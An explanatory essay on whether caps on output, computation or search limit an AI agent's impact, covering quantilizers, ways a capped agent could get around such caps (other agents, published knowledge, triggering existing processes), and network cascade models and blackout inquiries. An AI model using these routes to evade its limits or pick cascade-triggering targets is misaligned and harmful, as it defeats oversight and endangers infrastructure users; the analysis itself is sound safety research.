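*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains that once a designer limits how many times likelier than the baseline any action may become, no rule obtains a higher expected score than quantilizing. It describes the choice of q as a trade-off between the score and the guaranteed limit on unlisted harm.

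The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges in *New paper*, its announcement of Taylor's work, that the method depends heavily on the choice of baseline and behaves poorly in repeated games. Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If each decision has a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster, a million agents making a hundred decisions each could cause ten disasters on average.

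Carey identified another condition, which is that the actions must not have large benefits that the score leaves out. For example, 99 percent of the baseline's actions might each do one unit of unscored good, and the other 1 percent might each do 99 units of unscored harm. These effects average to zero, so the baseline looks safe, but a quantilizer with q = 1/100 might pick only from the harmful 1 percent and do 99 units of harm per decision. If unscored benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation of the baseline keeps a guarantee.

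Carey's experiments compared quantilizers with imitators and with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximize a score. The tasks were a car on a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted. In all three, the reinforcement learning agents exploited the score and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer beat imitation substantially only on the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Only the pinball game met the theorem's condition on unlisted benefits. The simulations were small, with at most a few thousand demonstrations each, so they show little about disasters that happen once in a billion decisions.

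### What twenty bits can select

A perfect optimizer whose entire output is an n-bit message does about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ, up to a fixed number of extra bits. The quantilizer's baseline consists of random messages, with shorter messages more likely.

1. Suppose the optimizer's best message is n bits long. Under the random baseline, a message of that length has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, less a constant factor. If a quantilizer keeps a top fraction no larger than that probability, everything it keeps is at least as good as the optimizer's message. So the quantilizer does at least as well.
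2. For the other direction, fix a program that generates a long list of strategies sampled from the baseline. On average, one strategy in 2ⁿ belongs to the best 2⁻ⁿ of the baseline. Among the first 10 × 2ⁿ entries, the chance that none belongs is about 1 in 22,000. The optimizer can therefore send the position of a good entry, which takes n bits plus three or four, and a fixed instruction to look it up and carry it out. Its own best message is at least as good as that.

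The second half assumes that the message can point to a program and that something in the world will run it. A cap on output then has the same effect as a limit on selection, and the cap's size in bits shows how much selection it allows. The table applies this to the disaster with a baseline chance of one in a billion.

| Fraction q | Bits of selection | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
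| 1/100 | 6.6 | 1 in 10 million |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 10 | about 1 in a million |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | about 1 in a thousand |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 30 | no limit |

Twenty bits of output, about four letters of the alphabet, are enough to choose one plan out of 1,048,576 or to send any six-digit passcode. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out any person alive. An output cap that lets an agent write one ordinary sentence therefore allows far more selection than the table covers.

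### Good answers are easier to find than the best one

A result about social networks illustrates a similar problem with caps on computation. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos asked which k people a company should persuade first so that a product spreads to as many others as possible by word of mouth. They proved that finding the best group is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that have no known ones. With 10,000 people and k = 10, there are about 3 × 10³³ possible groups.

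A simple greedy method avoids most of this work. It picks the most influential person, then whoever adds the most to that person's reach, and so on. In the main models, a person adds less to a large group than to a small one because their audiences overlap. At any stage, adding all ten members of the ideal group would close the gap between the current reach and the ideal, so at least one of them must close at least a tenth of it. The method's next pick does at least as well. After ten picks, at most 0.9¹⁰ of the gap remains, or about 35 percent. For larger groups this limit rises towards 1/e, about 37 percent, so the method always achieves at least about 63 percent of the best possible reach. It needs about 100,000 estimates of reach, each requiring many simulations, which an ordinary computer can do.

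On a network of physicists who had written papers together, the greedy method beat choosing the best-connected people by only about 18 percent in one of the models. So an agent could have achieved most of the effect by counting contacts, which takes almost no computation. An NP-hardness proof helps only against an agent that needs the best possible group, and few harmful purposes require that.

Part of the result favours search caps. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos showed that without diminishing returns, as when nobody acts until several of their contacts have, it can be NP-hard to find a group with even a small fraction of the best reach. Bank panics may sometimes work like this, since some depositors withdraw their money only once they see a queue. All the methods also need a map of who influences whom, which an outsider may not have.

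### Knowledge in place of force

Chaotic systems punish ignorance, but they let a well-informed agent act with very little force. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) how to hold a chaotic system near an unstable state with tiny adjustments. Touchette and Lloyd simulated their method on the logistic map, a simple model of a population that rises and falls:

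xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

At r = 3.7825, x keeps changing without settling. One value, x = 0.7355, would repeat forever, but any small deviation from it grows by a factor of about 1.78 at every step. The controller waits until x falls between 0.725 and 0.745, then changes r by seven times the deviation, which is never more than 0.074, or 2 percent of r. This correction shrinks a small deviation to about 0.42 of its size at each step. When Touchette and Lloyd switched the controller on at step 50, x settled near 0.7355, and it became chaotic again as soon as they switched it off at step 150.

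The controller needs measurements and waiting time to do this. A deviation that grows 1.78-fold each step adds about 0.83 bits of uncertainty, so by Touchette and Lloyd's theorem the controller has to measure roughly that much per step to keep up. Capping its measurements below that rate would stop it, even though a cap on force would hardly constrain it.

ISEE-3 is the best-known practical example. NASA launched the spacecraft in 1978 to study the solar wind from an orbit around a point about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, towards the Sun. In 1982, controllers moved it out of that orbit with a change in speed of about 4.5 metres per second, a running pace. For a craft of under half a tonne, this takes about one kilogram of hydrazine fuel. The spacecraft then flew past the Moon five times. The last flyby, in December 1983, took it within about 120 kilometres of the surface and sent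 it into an orbit around the Sun. In September 1985 it crossed the tail of Giacobini–Zinner, becoming the first spacecraft to cross a comet's tail.

Troy Shinbrot, Grebogi, Ott and Yorke cited the flight in a 1993 review in Nature, *Using small perturbations to control chaos*, as a journey of more than 50 million miles on small amounts of leftover fuel. That distance roughly matches how far the comet then was from Earth, about 44 million miles, but the spacecraft had travelled around a billion miles along its path around the Sun since its last lunar flyby.

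The phrase "small amounts of fuel" also leaves out later course corrections and energy from other sources. The kilogram covers only the departure, and the corrections needed extra fuel. The launch rocket had already given the craft nearly enough energy to escape the Earth, and the Moon's motion supplied much of the rest. If the flybys changed the craft's speed by a kilometre per second, they changed the Moon's by less than 10⁻¹⁷ metres per second. So the flight is an example of a trigger applied at a favourable position, with energy from elsewhere.

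Finding the route took specialists in orbital mechanics, led by the NASA engineer Robert Farquhar, as well as computers and a network of tracking stations. A tight cap on fuel would not have prevented the flight, but a tight cap on computation or tracking probably would have. This case most favours a cap on search, but the argument does not extend to systems with a finite predictability horizon, where no amount of search is enough.

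### When someone else pays for the search

A cap on search counts what the capped agent spends, but the agent may not have to do the searching.

- **Published knowledge.** The orbital methods behind ISEE-3 are now in textbooks, so a student can start where Farquhar's team finished. Background knowledge also makes each new observation more useful. In an example from Chernowitz (2026), in *Leveraged Learning*, a learner has to discover the answers to two yes-or-no questions and already knows that they differ. One answer then settles both, so the learner receives one bit and clears up two. This doesn't violate Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because the prior knowledge had already halved the total uncertainty. But a cap that counts only new observations would miss it.
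- **Earlier discoverers.** Someone may spend a year finding a flaw in a program and then sell a tool that exploits it in a minute. The buyer pays a price, which can be far below the cost of discovery when there are many buyers.
- **Luck.** A one-in-a-billion action needs no search if a billion agents each try something at random. A cap on each agent does not limit how many agents there are.
- **Other agents.** A thousand agents can each search a thousandth of the possibilities and share what they find. One agent can also ask a better-equipped one, or a person, who may not know what the answer is for.
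- **Processes already in the world.** A short message can start something large that somebody else built, such as an update system that installs software on a million computers. The message only has to name the process and tell it to start.

This last route explains why the bound on short outputs gives less protection than it seems to. The bound compares a message with random messages sent to the same world. If a 20-bit code launches a missile, a random 20-bit message launches it with a probability of about one in a million, and an agent that knows the code launches it every time. The agent stays within the limit on selection, but the effect is enormous because the world already contains a missile that a 20-bit code can launch. Longer codes would help, though the agent could still read the code from a note on someone's desk.

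### Does complexity theory protect us?

Some writers have hoped that the difficulty of computation will limit what powerful agents can do. Ramez Naam argued that most interesting problems become steeply harder as they grow. If the effort of designing an AI is proportional to the square of the AI's intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 70 percent as intelligent as itself (√2/2).

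Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that such arguments misuse the theory. An AI could copy itself using few resources, and the copy would be just as intelligent. Hardness results generally concern exact answers to the worst cases, while real agents need approximate answers to typical ones. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length.

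Gwern also argued that small advantages can have large consequences when they accumulate. Based on 2016 ratings, the strongest chess program would score about 94 percent in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would have about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. Complexity theory puts the same asymptotic limits on both players and does not predict who wins.

Agents can also avoid a hard search by solving a different problem. Strong ciphers are one of the few cases where the difficulty of search clearly protects something. Guessing a random 128-bit key takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ attempts on average, or more than five billion billion years at a trillion attempts per second. But anyone who wants the message will look for a stolen key or a careless employee instead, so the message is only as safe as the easiest way around the cipher. The documents that Edward Snowden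 leaked showed the US National Security Agency getting around encryption by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and obtaining keys through legal orders.

Gwern's point that a powerful agent can always use more computers does not apply to an agent under a cap on computation. His other points still apply, because approximation and specialized methods reduce how much computation an agent needs, and a trained system can benefit from computation done years before the cap applied. But his examples show only that hard problems often have good-enough solutions that take little computation, not that they always do. He concludes only that complexity theory shows neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent, and that anyone who wants tighter limits has to analyse how computation translates into performance on particular tasks and then into consequences.

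### What a cap on search could guarantee

For very short outputs there is a guarantee that holds whatever the agent wants. Suppose that the agent may send one message of n bits, that no message does negative harm, and that a randomly chosen message does harm h on average. The worst message cannot do more harm than all 2ⁿ messages put together, so

worst harm ≤ 2ⁿ × h.

Halving h halves the ceiling, and so does removing one bit from the allowance if h stays the same. But h is hard to measure. If one message in a million is disastrous, a test of 10,000 random messages has about a 99 percent chance of finding none, and the tester would conclude that h is close to zero. Quantilizers have the same problem. To be 95 percent confident from observation alone that a baseline causes disaster no more than once in a billion decisions, someone would need to see about three billion decisions without a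 disaster.

To guarantee that resource limits bound the impact of an agent that thinks for itself, someone would have to prove a minimum amount of search that any harmful plan requires, given everything the agent already knows or can obtain from others. Computer scientists have proved very few such minimums for realistic problems, and even the security of ciphers depends on unproven assumptions. The minimum can also drop suddenly if someone publishes the answer or develops a faster method.

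A cap on search can do more against agents that mean no harm than against hostile ones. It makes harmless-minded agents less likely to stumble on strange and extreme strategies, and a quantilizer gives a numerical bound on the remaining risk if its baseline is sound. A cap can also delay a hostile agent that has to discover something new, as long as the discovery still takes a lot of computation, but it does almost nothing to stop one that already knows a harmful action. A cap tight enough to keep an agent from finding harmful plans may also keep it from finding useful ones, because both often take the same kind of computation.

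## Simulated cascades in networks

The amount of search needed to find a harmful plan depends partly on how many harmful actions exist and whether they look different from harmless ones. In a simulated network, researchers can break any part and see what follows, which they can't do with a real power grid. The results show that a cascade is possible and how it works, but not how often cascades happen in the world, because they depend largely on the connections and spare capacity the modeler chose.

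### A sandpile on squared paper

Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published the best-known cascade model in 1987. In it, grains drop one at a time onto random cells of a square grid. A cell that reaches four grains topples and sends one grain to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that go over the edge are lost. The next grain drops only when every cell holds three grains or fewer.

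On an empty 3 × 3 grid, a grain dropped in the middle stays there. If each of the nine cells already holds three grains, the same grain sets off ten topplings, and twelve grains fall off the edge. Nearly all the grains that fall were already on the grid, so the added grain only triggers the cascade.

Shilo and Biham, in *Sandpile models and random walkers on finite lattices*, explain how the average avalanche size depends on the size of the pile. Each grain moves like a random walker until it falls off the edge. Once the pile has stopped growing, one grain leaves, on average, for every grain added. The average number of single-grain moves in an avalanche must therefore equal the average number of moves a grain makes between landing and falling off. A random walker needs about four times as many steps to get twice as far, so the average avalanche size grows roughly with the square of the pile's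 width.

On the 3 × 3 grid, a random walk takes an average of 4.5 steps to leave the grid from the middle, 3.5 from a side cell and 2.75 from a corner. The average over all nine cells is about 3.3. For a grid L cells wide, Shilo and Biham fitted the average as 0.14L² + 0.56L. Adding one grain therefore leads to about 1,460 moves on average at a width of 100 and about 140,000 at a width of 1,000.

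An agent limited to B random grains has an expected effect of B times this average, so halving the cap halves it. But the average effect per grain depends on the width of the pile, which the person setting the cap may not control.

Avalanches vary widely in size. *Bak–Tang–Wiesenfeld model for various topologies and ranges of interaction* (2026) puts the exponent of their size distribution at about 1.21 for several grid shapes, so avalanches of 1,000 to 10,000 topplings are only about 1.6 times rarer than avalanches of 100 to 1,000. According to *On the scaling behavior of the abelian sandpile model*, an avalanche that starts r cells from the edge reaches it with a probability proportional to 1/√r, and avalanches that reach the edge push about √r grains off it on average. Starting four times further from the edge therefore halves the chance of losing any grains and doubles the average loss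 when it happens.

The preprint *Sandpile avalanches in two dimensions are finite* (Bou-Rabee, 2026) proves that one grain added to an infinite grid has probability zero of starting an avalanche that never stops. Bou-Rabee developed the proof with AI models and maintains a machine-checkable version that takes some standard results as given. Earlier work had shown that the average radius of an avalanche is infinite, so a cap of one grain does not bound the expected distance an avalanche travels, even though every avalanche stops.

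Real piles behave somewhat differently from the model. In *OFC-like Behavior in Experimental Granular Piles*, Duplat, Douin and colleagues (2026) dropped more than 55,000 identical steel beads, one by one, onto a pile between two glass plates, and photographed the pile after each. They ran the experiment with smooth beads and again with rougher ones. In each run, about 8,000 of the dropped beads moved nothing, and the largest avalanches moved roughly 900 beads, about a quarter of the pile. The exponent was 1.58 for the smooth beads and 1.83 for the rough ones, well above the model's value. Extra friction made large avalanches rarer but hardly reduced the size of the largest.

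Duplat and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the shape of the pile whether the next bead would move more than 100 others. On a test set with equal numbers of large and small events, it was right 59.8 percent of the time for smooth beads and 55.9 percent for rough ones, where guessing would give 50. At the actual frequencies of large and small events, false alarms far outnumbered correct warnings. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) reports that researchers have found power laws in a great many phenomena but have no accepted explanation of what the exponent should be. The sandpile is therefore more useful as evidence that identical triggers can have very different effects than as a source of numbers for other systems.

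### Thresholds and the cascade window

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes decisions instead of grains. Each person in a network is either off or on, and switches on permanently once at least a fraction φ of their neighbours are on. A simulation links 10,000 people at random, switches one on, and rechecks the others until nothing changes.

When φ = 0.18, one active neighbour is enough to switch on someone with five neighbours (20 percent) but not someone with six (17 percent), who needs two. Activation can therefore spread from a single seed at first only through people with five or fewer neighbours.

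Watts's condition for a large cascade works like the reproduction number R. Follow a link from someone who is on to one of their neighbours. If that neighbour switches on, the change can continue along their other links, and R is the average number of links that open in this way. With random links and z neighbours on average, the condition at φ = 0.18 becomes

R = z e⁻ᶻ (1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6) > 1.

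| Average number of neighbours (z) | R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

When people have one neighbour each, they form small separate groups, and a change cannot spread from one group to another. With ten neighbours each, almost everyone has too many for a single one to sway them. Watts called the range between these extremes the cascade window, where a single seed can convert most of the network.

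The formula predicts that the upper edge of the window is at about 5.8 neighbours, but Watts's simulations produced a cascade at 6.14. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) also found cascades beyond the predicted edge and attributed them to changes that spread between separate clusters of easily converted people.

Watts ran 1,000 trials with an average of 6.14 neighbours per person. One seed converted the whole network, and the cascades in the other trials stayed small. Someone who had seen only the small cascades would have judged the network very stable, and nothing about the successful seed distinguished it in advance. Near the lower edge, though, the best-connected people are much more likely than others to start a large cascade, so counting contacts would again help an agent choose a good seed.

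Inside the window, large cascades spread beyond the easily converted people who carried them at first and reached nearly everyone the network connected. Outside it, the number of initiators matters a great deal. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that large cascades occur at any threshold if there are enough initiators. A cap on how many people an agent can win over may therefore protect a network outside the window but fail in one inside it, and we can't tell from the agent's budget which kind of network it faces.

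Comparisons with real networks give mixed results. *The unreasonable effectiveness of tree-based theory for networks with clustering* (2010) compared the theory with simulations on maps of real networks. The theory correctly located the point of sudden change for a Facebook network and a map of the Internet, but not for the other examples. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) describes cases in which people responded to thresholds but mass adoption did not come from a single seed, and theorists have since added spontaneous adopters to the model. Watts found that differences in people's thresholds make a network more vulnerable to cascades, while differences in their number of neighbours make it less so. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) describes how the two combine as a question earlier studies left open.

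### Two networks that need each other

A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need power. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, turned this mutual dependence into a procedure:

1. Build two random networks, A and B, of equal size, and pair each node in A with one in B. If either member of a pair fails, so does the other.
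2. Remove a random share of the nodes in A, along with their partners in B.
3. In A, keep only the largest connected cluster. Every node outside it fails, and so does its partner.
4. Do the same in B, then in A again, until no more nodes fail.

If nodes have four links each on average, a single network shrinks gradually as nodes are removed and keeps a large connected cluster until about 75 percent of them are gone. The paired networks collapse once about 39 percent are removed, when the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31 percent to almost none.

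Losing 39 percent of a network is not a small trigger. In general, the network collapses when the surviving share of nodes falls below 2.4554 divided by the average number of links per node. At an average of 2.5 links, a loss of 1.8 percent is enough, which is still about 1,800 nodes in a network of 100,000. The model supports the idea that a small trigger can have large effects only for systems close to the threshold, where other causes have already done most of the damage.

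Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes slightly past the predicted point of collapse. Some networks kept a large working cluster, while others collapsed completely. Before collapsing, the failing networks reached a plateau where little changed from one round to the next, and an operator at that stage might conclude that the worst was over.

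According to *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023), the theory went without proof in real systems until physicists built a laboratory version, because nobody can run this experiment on real infrastructure. *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* (2024) describes the apparatus, two grids of superconducting material that can heat each other. A superconductor carries current without resistance while it stays cold enough. When part of one grid loses this property, it gives off heat, which can make parts of the other grid lose it too. As the current changed, both grids switched abruptly between having resistance and having none. Small samples gave off too little heat for this to happen.

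*Multilayer network science* (2025), a review, treats these results as confirmation of the theory. *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) argues that a single layer can behave the same way if it gives off enough heat. The experiments are good evidence that mutual dependence can make a breakdown abrupt, but weak evidence about cities, where a telephone exchange with a backup battery does not fail as soon as its power station does.

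### Overload

Failures can also spread because the surviving parts have to take over the work of the failed ones. For example, a river might have a short bridge that nearly everyone uses and a long one that few people need. If the short bridge closes, all the traffic moves to the long one, which jams and leaves the two banks cut off from each other.

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, sent one unit of traffic between every pair of nodes along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is its initial load plus a fixed percentage. They removed one node, recalculated the shortest paths, removed every node whose load now exceeded its capacity, and repeated the last two steps.

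Motter and Lai compared removing a random node with removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes in networks of about 5,000 nodes, a few of which had very many links. With 20 percent spare capacity, removing a random node had almost no effect, while removing one heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with 100 percent spare capacity, the network lost more than a fifth of its nodes after the targeted removal. When every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with only 5 percent spare capacity.

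They repeated the simulation on a map of the western United States power grid with 4,941 nodes. Removing a heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its original size, even with 100 percent spare capacity. Removing random nodes or the nodes with the most links did not start large cascades. To start one, an agent would therefore have to work out the loads, which means finding the shortest paths between about 12 million pairs of nodes. An ordinary computer can do this quickly, so the main obstacle would be getting the map.

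This result is not a forecast for the actual grid, because electricity divides among all available routes instead of following the shortest path, and operators intervene. The finding that random failures are harmless also depends on the model's rules. In *A model for cascading failures in complex networks*, overload reduces the efficiency of links instead of removing nodes, and with 1 percent spare capacity, losing one random node reduced the efficiency of a 2,000-node network by 40 percent. By contrast, *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review of the field, concludes from the Motter–Lai model that removing one random node is a poor way to dismantle a network even when capacity is low.

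*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) gives an example in which the failure of one link overloads others far away, so watching only the neighbourhood of a fault may miss some overloads.

### Designs that fit yesterday's sparks

Engineers can make large failures rare by preparing for the shocks they expect. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* examines the downside of this with a model forest on a 32 × 32 grid. A spark lands on a random cell, more often in some areas than in others. If it hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The designer arranges trees and empty cells so that as many trees as possible survive on average.

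Suppose a forest has 100 trees in the west and 100 in the east, 99 percent of sparks fall in the west, and the budget covers nine firebreaks. Putting all nine in the west divides it into ten plots of ten trees, so the average fire burns 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9 trees. If sparks start falling evenly across the forest, the average rises to 55, and an arsonist who picks the east burns 100. Putting four firebreaks on each side instead makes plots of 20 trees, so every fire burns 20.

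Carlson and Doyle's optimized forests behave like the first design. They put many small plots where sparks are common and leave large ones where sparks are rare, and on average more than 90 percent of the grid's cells still have trees after a spark. But one tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, and if sparks fall evenly, large fires become more common than small ones. Such a design doesn't account for an agent that chooses where to strike, because its target can't be predicted from past sparks.

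Carlson and Doyle stressed that the model does not realistically represent any specific system. *Re-inventing Willis*, a critical review, objects that the model's power law for failure sizes follows from other power laws that they assumed. This weakens the model as an explanation of real statistics, but the model is still fragile because of where the firebreaks are. The fragility is also partly the designer's choice. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* describes a variant that avoids total ruin, as the even firebreaks above do, and finds it more robust even when the designer makes no errors.

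### Rare triggers and small triggers

Most triggers do little, which protects mainly against accidental cascades. If one action in 1,000 sets off a cascade, as in Watts's trials near the upper edge, an agent that acts at random has about a 1 percent chance of causing one in ten actions and about a 63 percent chance in 1,000. An agent with a map of one of Motter and Lai's networks can instead choose a node whose failure is likely to set off a cascade.

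The size of a trigger does not predict the size of the cascade. When every trigger is an identical grain or a single seed, a resource cap cannot require a smaller one. As with outbreaks, a tighter cap can therefore make a cascade less likely without making it any smaller.

How much warning people would get depends on the distribution of cascade sizes. Under a power law, medium-sized cascades happen regularly and show that larger ones are possible. Near the upper edge of Watts's window, almost all cascades are tiny, but very rarely one spreads through the whole network, so a history without large cascades is weak evidence of safety. Watts wrote in 2002 that there was too little data on real cascade sizes to determine which pattern fits which system.

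## Blackouts and market crashes: statistics and official inquiries

Watts had too little data on the sizes of real cascades, but power companies have recorded the sizes of their blackouts for decades. In the United States, they must report any disturbance that interrupts more than 50,000 customers or 300 megawatts (MW) of demand. One megawatt serves about 300 American customers on average.

### How large blackouts get

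*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) plotted the sizes of North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and collected similar studies from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. In each country, blackout frequency fell with size roughly as a power law, with exponents between 1.3 and 2.0.

At an exponent of 2, blackouts of 10,000 to 20,000 MW are ten times rarer than blackouts of 1,000 to 2,000 MW but about ten times larger, so the two groups cause the same total loss. At 1.6, the exponent for Sweden and New Zealand, the larger blackouts are only four times rarer and cause two and a half times the total loss.

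Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, extended the record to 2006. They merged duplicate reports, adjusted sizes for growth in demand, and were left with 317 blackouts of at least 300 MW. Above about 1,000 MW, the probability that a blackout exceeds a size X was

(1,012 / X)^1.2, with X in megawatts.

This exponent describes the share of blackouts larger than X, so it is one lower than the exponent Dobson and colleagues would give for the same data. By this formula, half of these blackouts exceed 1,800 MW, one in 16 exceeds 10,000 MW, and about one in 140 exceeds 61,800 MW, the size of the 2003 blackout. Independent failures would tend to produce an exponential distribution of sizes. If the sizes followed that distribution with the same median, about one in 10²³ blackouts would be as large as the one in 2003.

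The average blackout under this formula is about 6,100 MW, more than three times the median, and the largest 1 percent of blackouts account for 46 percent of all the load lost. Someone who observed fifty blackouts would probably see none of that 1 percent and would underestimate the average. The fitted exponent is uncertain by 0.1 in either direction, which puts the average between 4,400 and 11,100 MW. At an exponent of 1, the formula gives an infinite average. A real grid can't lose more load than it has, so its average is finite, but that average depends heavily on the size of the largest possible failure.

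The power law is less certain for Europe. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found only moderate support for it, because the record contained few very large events.

Dobson and colleagues suggested that grids drift towards the point where each failure causes about one more on average (R = 1). While blackouts are rare, companies save money by running lines closer to their limits. After a large blackout they add capacity, and demand then grows into it. The researchers reproduced this drift in a simulation but did not show that it explains the real data. If real grids do drift this way, a fault that a grid absorbs easily one year may spread a few years later. Hines and colleagues found that blackouts also vary with the time of day and are 3.9 times as frequent between 3 and 7 pm as between 11 pm and 2 am. This is partly because of afternoon storms and perhaps also because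 lines carry more power then.

Blackout statistics measure how much load was lost but not how small the trigger was. Hurricanes and ice storms, which are not small triggers, caused many of the largest blackouts. Hines and colleagues also found that many reports lacked enough detail to identify a cascade. Evidence that small triggers can cause large blackouts therefore has to come from inquiries into particular events.

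### North America, 14 August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The cascade began in the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Shortly after 2:14 pm, the alarm software in its control room stopped working, and the operators did not notice. At 3:05 pm, a high-voltage line near Cleveland sagged into a tree and shut down, although it was carrying less than half of its rated load. Its power moved to other lines. Two more large lines touched trees and shut down at 3:32 and 3:41, and smaller lines began to fail one after another.

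At 4:05:57 pm, the failures disconnected the Sammis–Star line, a major route for power into northern Ohio. A protective device reacted to the line's heavy load and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. Power then surged around the Great Lakes along other routes, and by 4:13 pm more than 500 generating units had shut down.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) groups the causes under poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition that afternoon, inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate support from the regional organizations that were supposed to detect such problems. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) adds that FirstEnergy's area was short of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage but does no useful work.

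The cascade took an hour to get out of control. The Task Force concluded that operators could have stopped it by disconnecting about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed. That is about 2.4 percent of the load eventually lost. But the operators did not know they needed to do this.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In the Iberian blackout, operators had only seconds to respond. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin et al., 2025) estimates that the blackout affected about 60 million people. Spain lost its entire load of 25,638 MW, and Portugal lost its entire load of 5,900 MW.

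The problem was voltage, which lightly loaded lines push up by producing reactive power and generators can hold down by absorbing it. Voltages in Spain had been fluctuating since 10:30 that morning. Around noon, operators also saw power oscillating between parts of the grid. They damped the oscillations by switching on extra lines and reducing the flow to France. This raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits.

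ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the panel that European grid operators set up to investigate, gives most of the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada shuts down and cuts off 355 MW of wind and solar power |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
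| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Both countries are completely without power |

The last of these times comes from the trade publication Digital Substation. The collapse was complete 32 seconds after the Granada trip, and the load lost was about 89 times the power that trip removed.

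Each disconnection made the next more likely. A plant that shut down stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output carried less power. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect to protect their equipment. Automatic systems cut off customers to stop the collapse, but this corrects a shortage of generation and does not lower excessive voltage.

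The panel named no single root cause. It described several weaknesses that allowed the voltage to rise unchecked:

- **Small margin.** Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which plants disconnect. Portugal's limit was 420.
- **Weak control.** Most renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less than operators expected.
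- **Manual equipment.** Operators had to connect shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage, by hand. At 12:32 they had only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- **Protection settings.** Many plants had settings that did not meet the requirements, and some disconnected too early.

These weaknesses existed before that day, so the Granada trip was only a very small part of what caused the blackout. Digital Substation reports that operators' calculations showed the grid was "N-1 secure" all morning, meaning it could lose any single component and keep working. That test did not cover the possibility that one loss would raise the voltage enough to cause another.

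European operators' incident scale also gave little warning. According to *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report, none of the earlier oscillations met the scale's criteria. The high voltage in Spain didn't meet them either, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale counts only violations longer than 30 seconds.

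### When money does limit effect

The initial faults in the 2003 and 2025 blackouts had almost nothing to do with how much anyone spent. Calm markets, by contrast, offer some of the best evidence that a cap on money can limit impact.

When a trader buys or sells a large quantity of shares, the price moves against them. They usually split the order into small pieces, and researchers call the whole set of pieces a metaorder. Its effect follows what they call the square-root law:

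price change ≈ c × σ × √(Q / V)

Here Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the market's daily volume, σ is the typical daily price move, and c is a constant somewhat below one in many measurements. If c is 0.7 and σ is 2 percent, an order for 1 percent of the daily volume moves the price by about 0.14 percent. An order a quarter as large moves it half as much.

*Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) tested the law on about 100 million metaorders in about a thousand stocks, using eight years of data from every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The exponent was close to one half for individual stocks and for individual traders. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) found that the law also holds for the small pieces of an order, and that each piece's effect on the price fades with time.

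Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple shares. A square-root curve fitted the data much better than a straight line, and c was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. When Vasaikar randomly shuffled which trades were purchases and which were sales, accuracy in predicting the direction of the price change fell from 86 percent to 51 percent, about the same as guessing. This is weaker evidence than the Tokyo survey, because it covers one stock and Vasaikar had to reconstruct the metaorders from anonymous trades.

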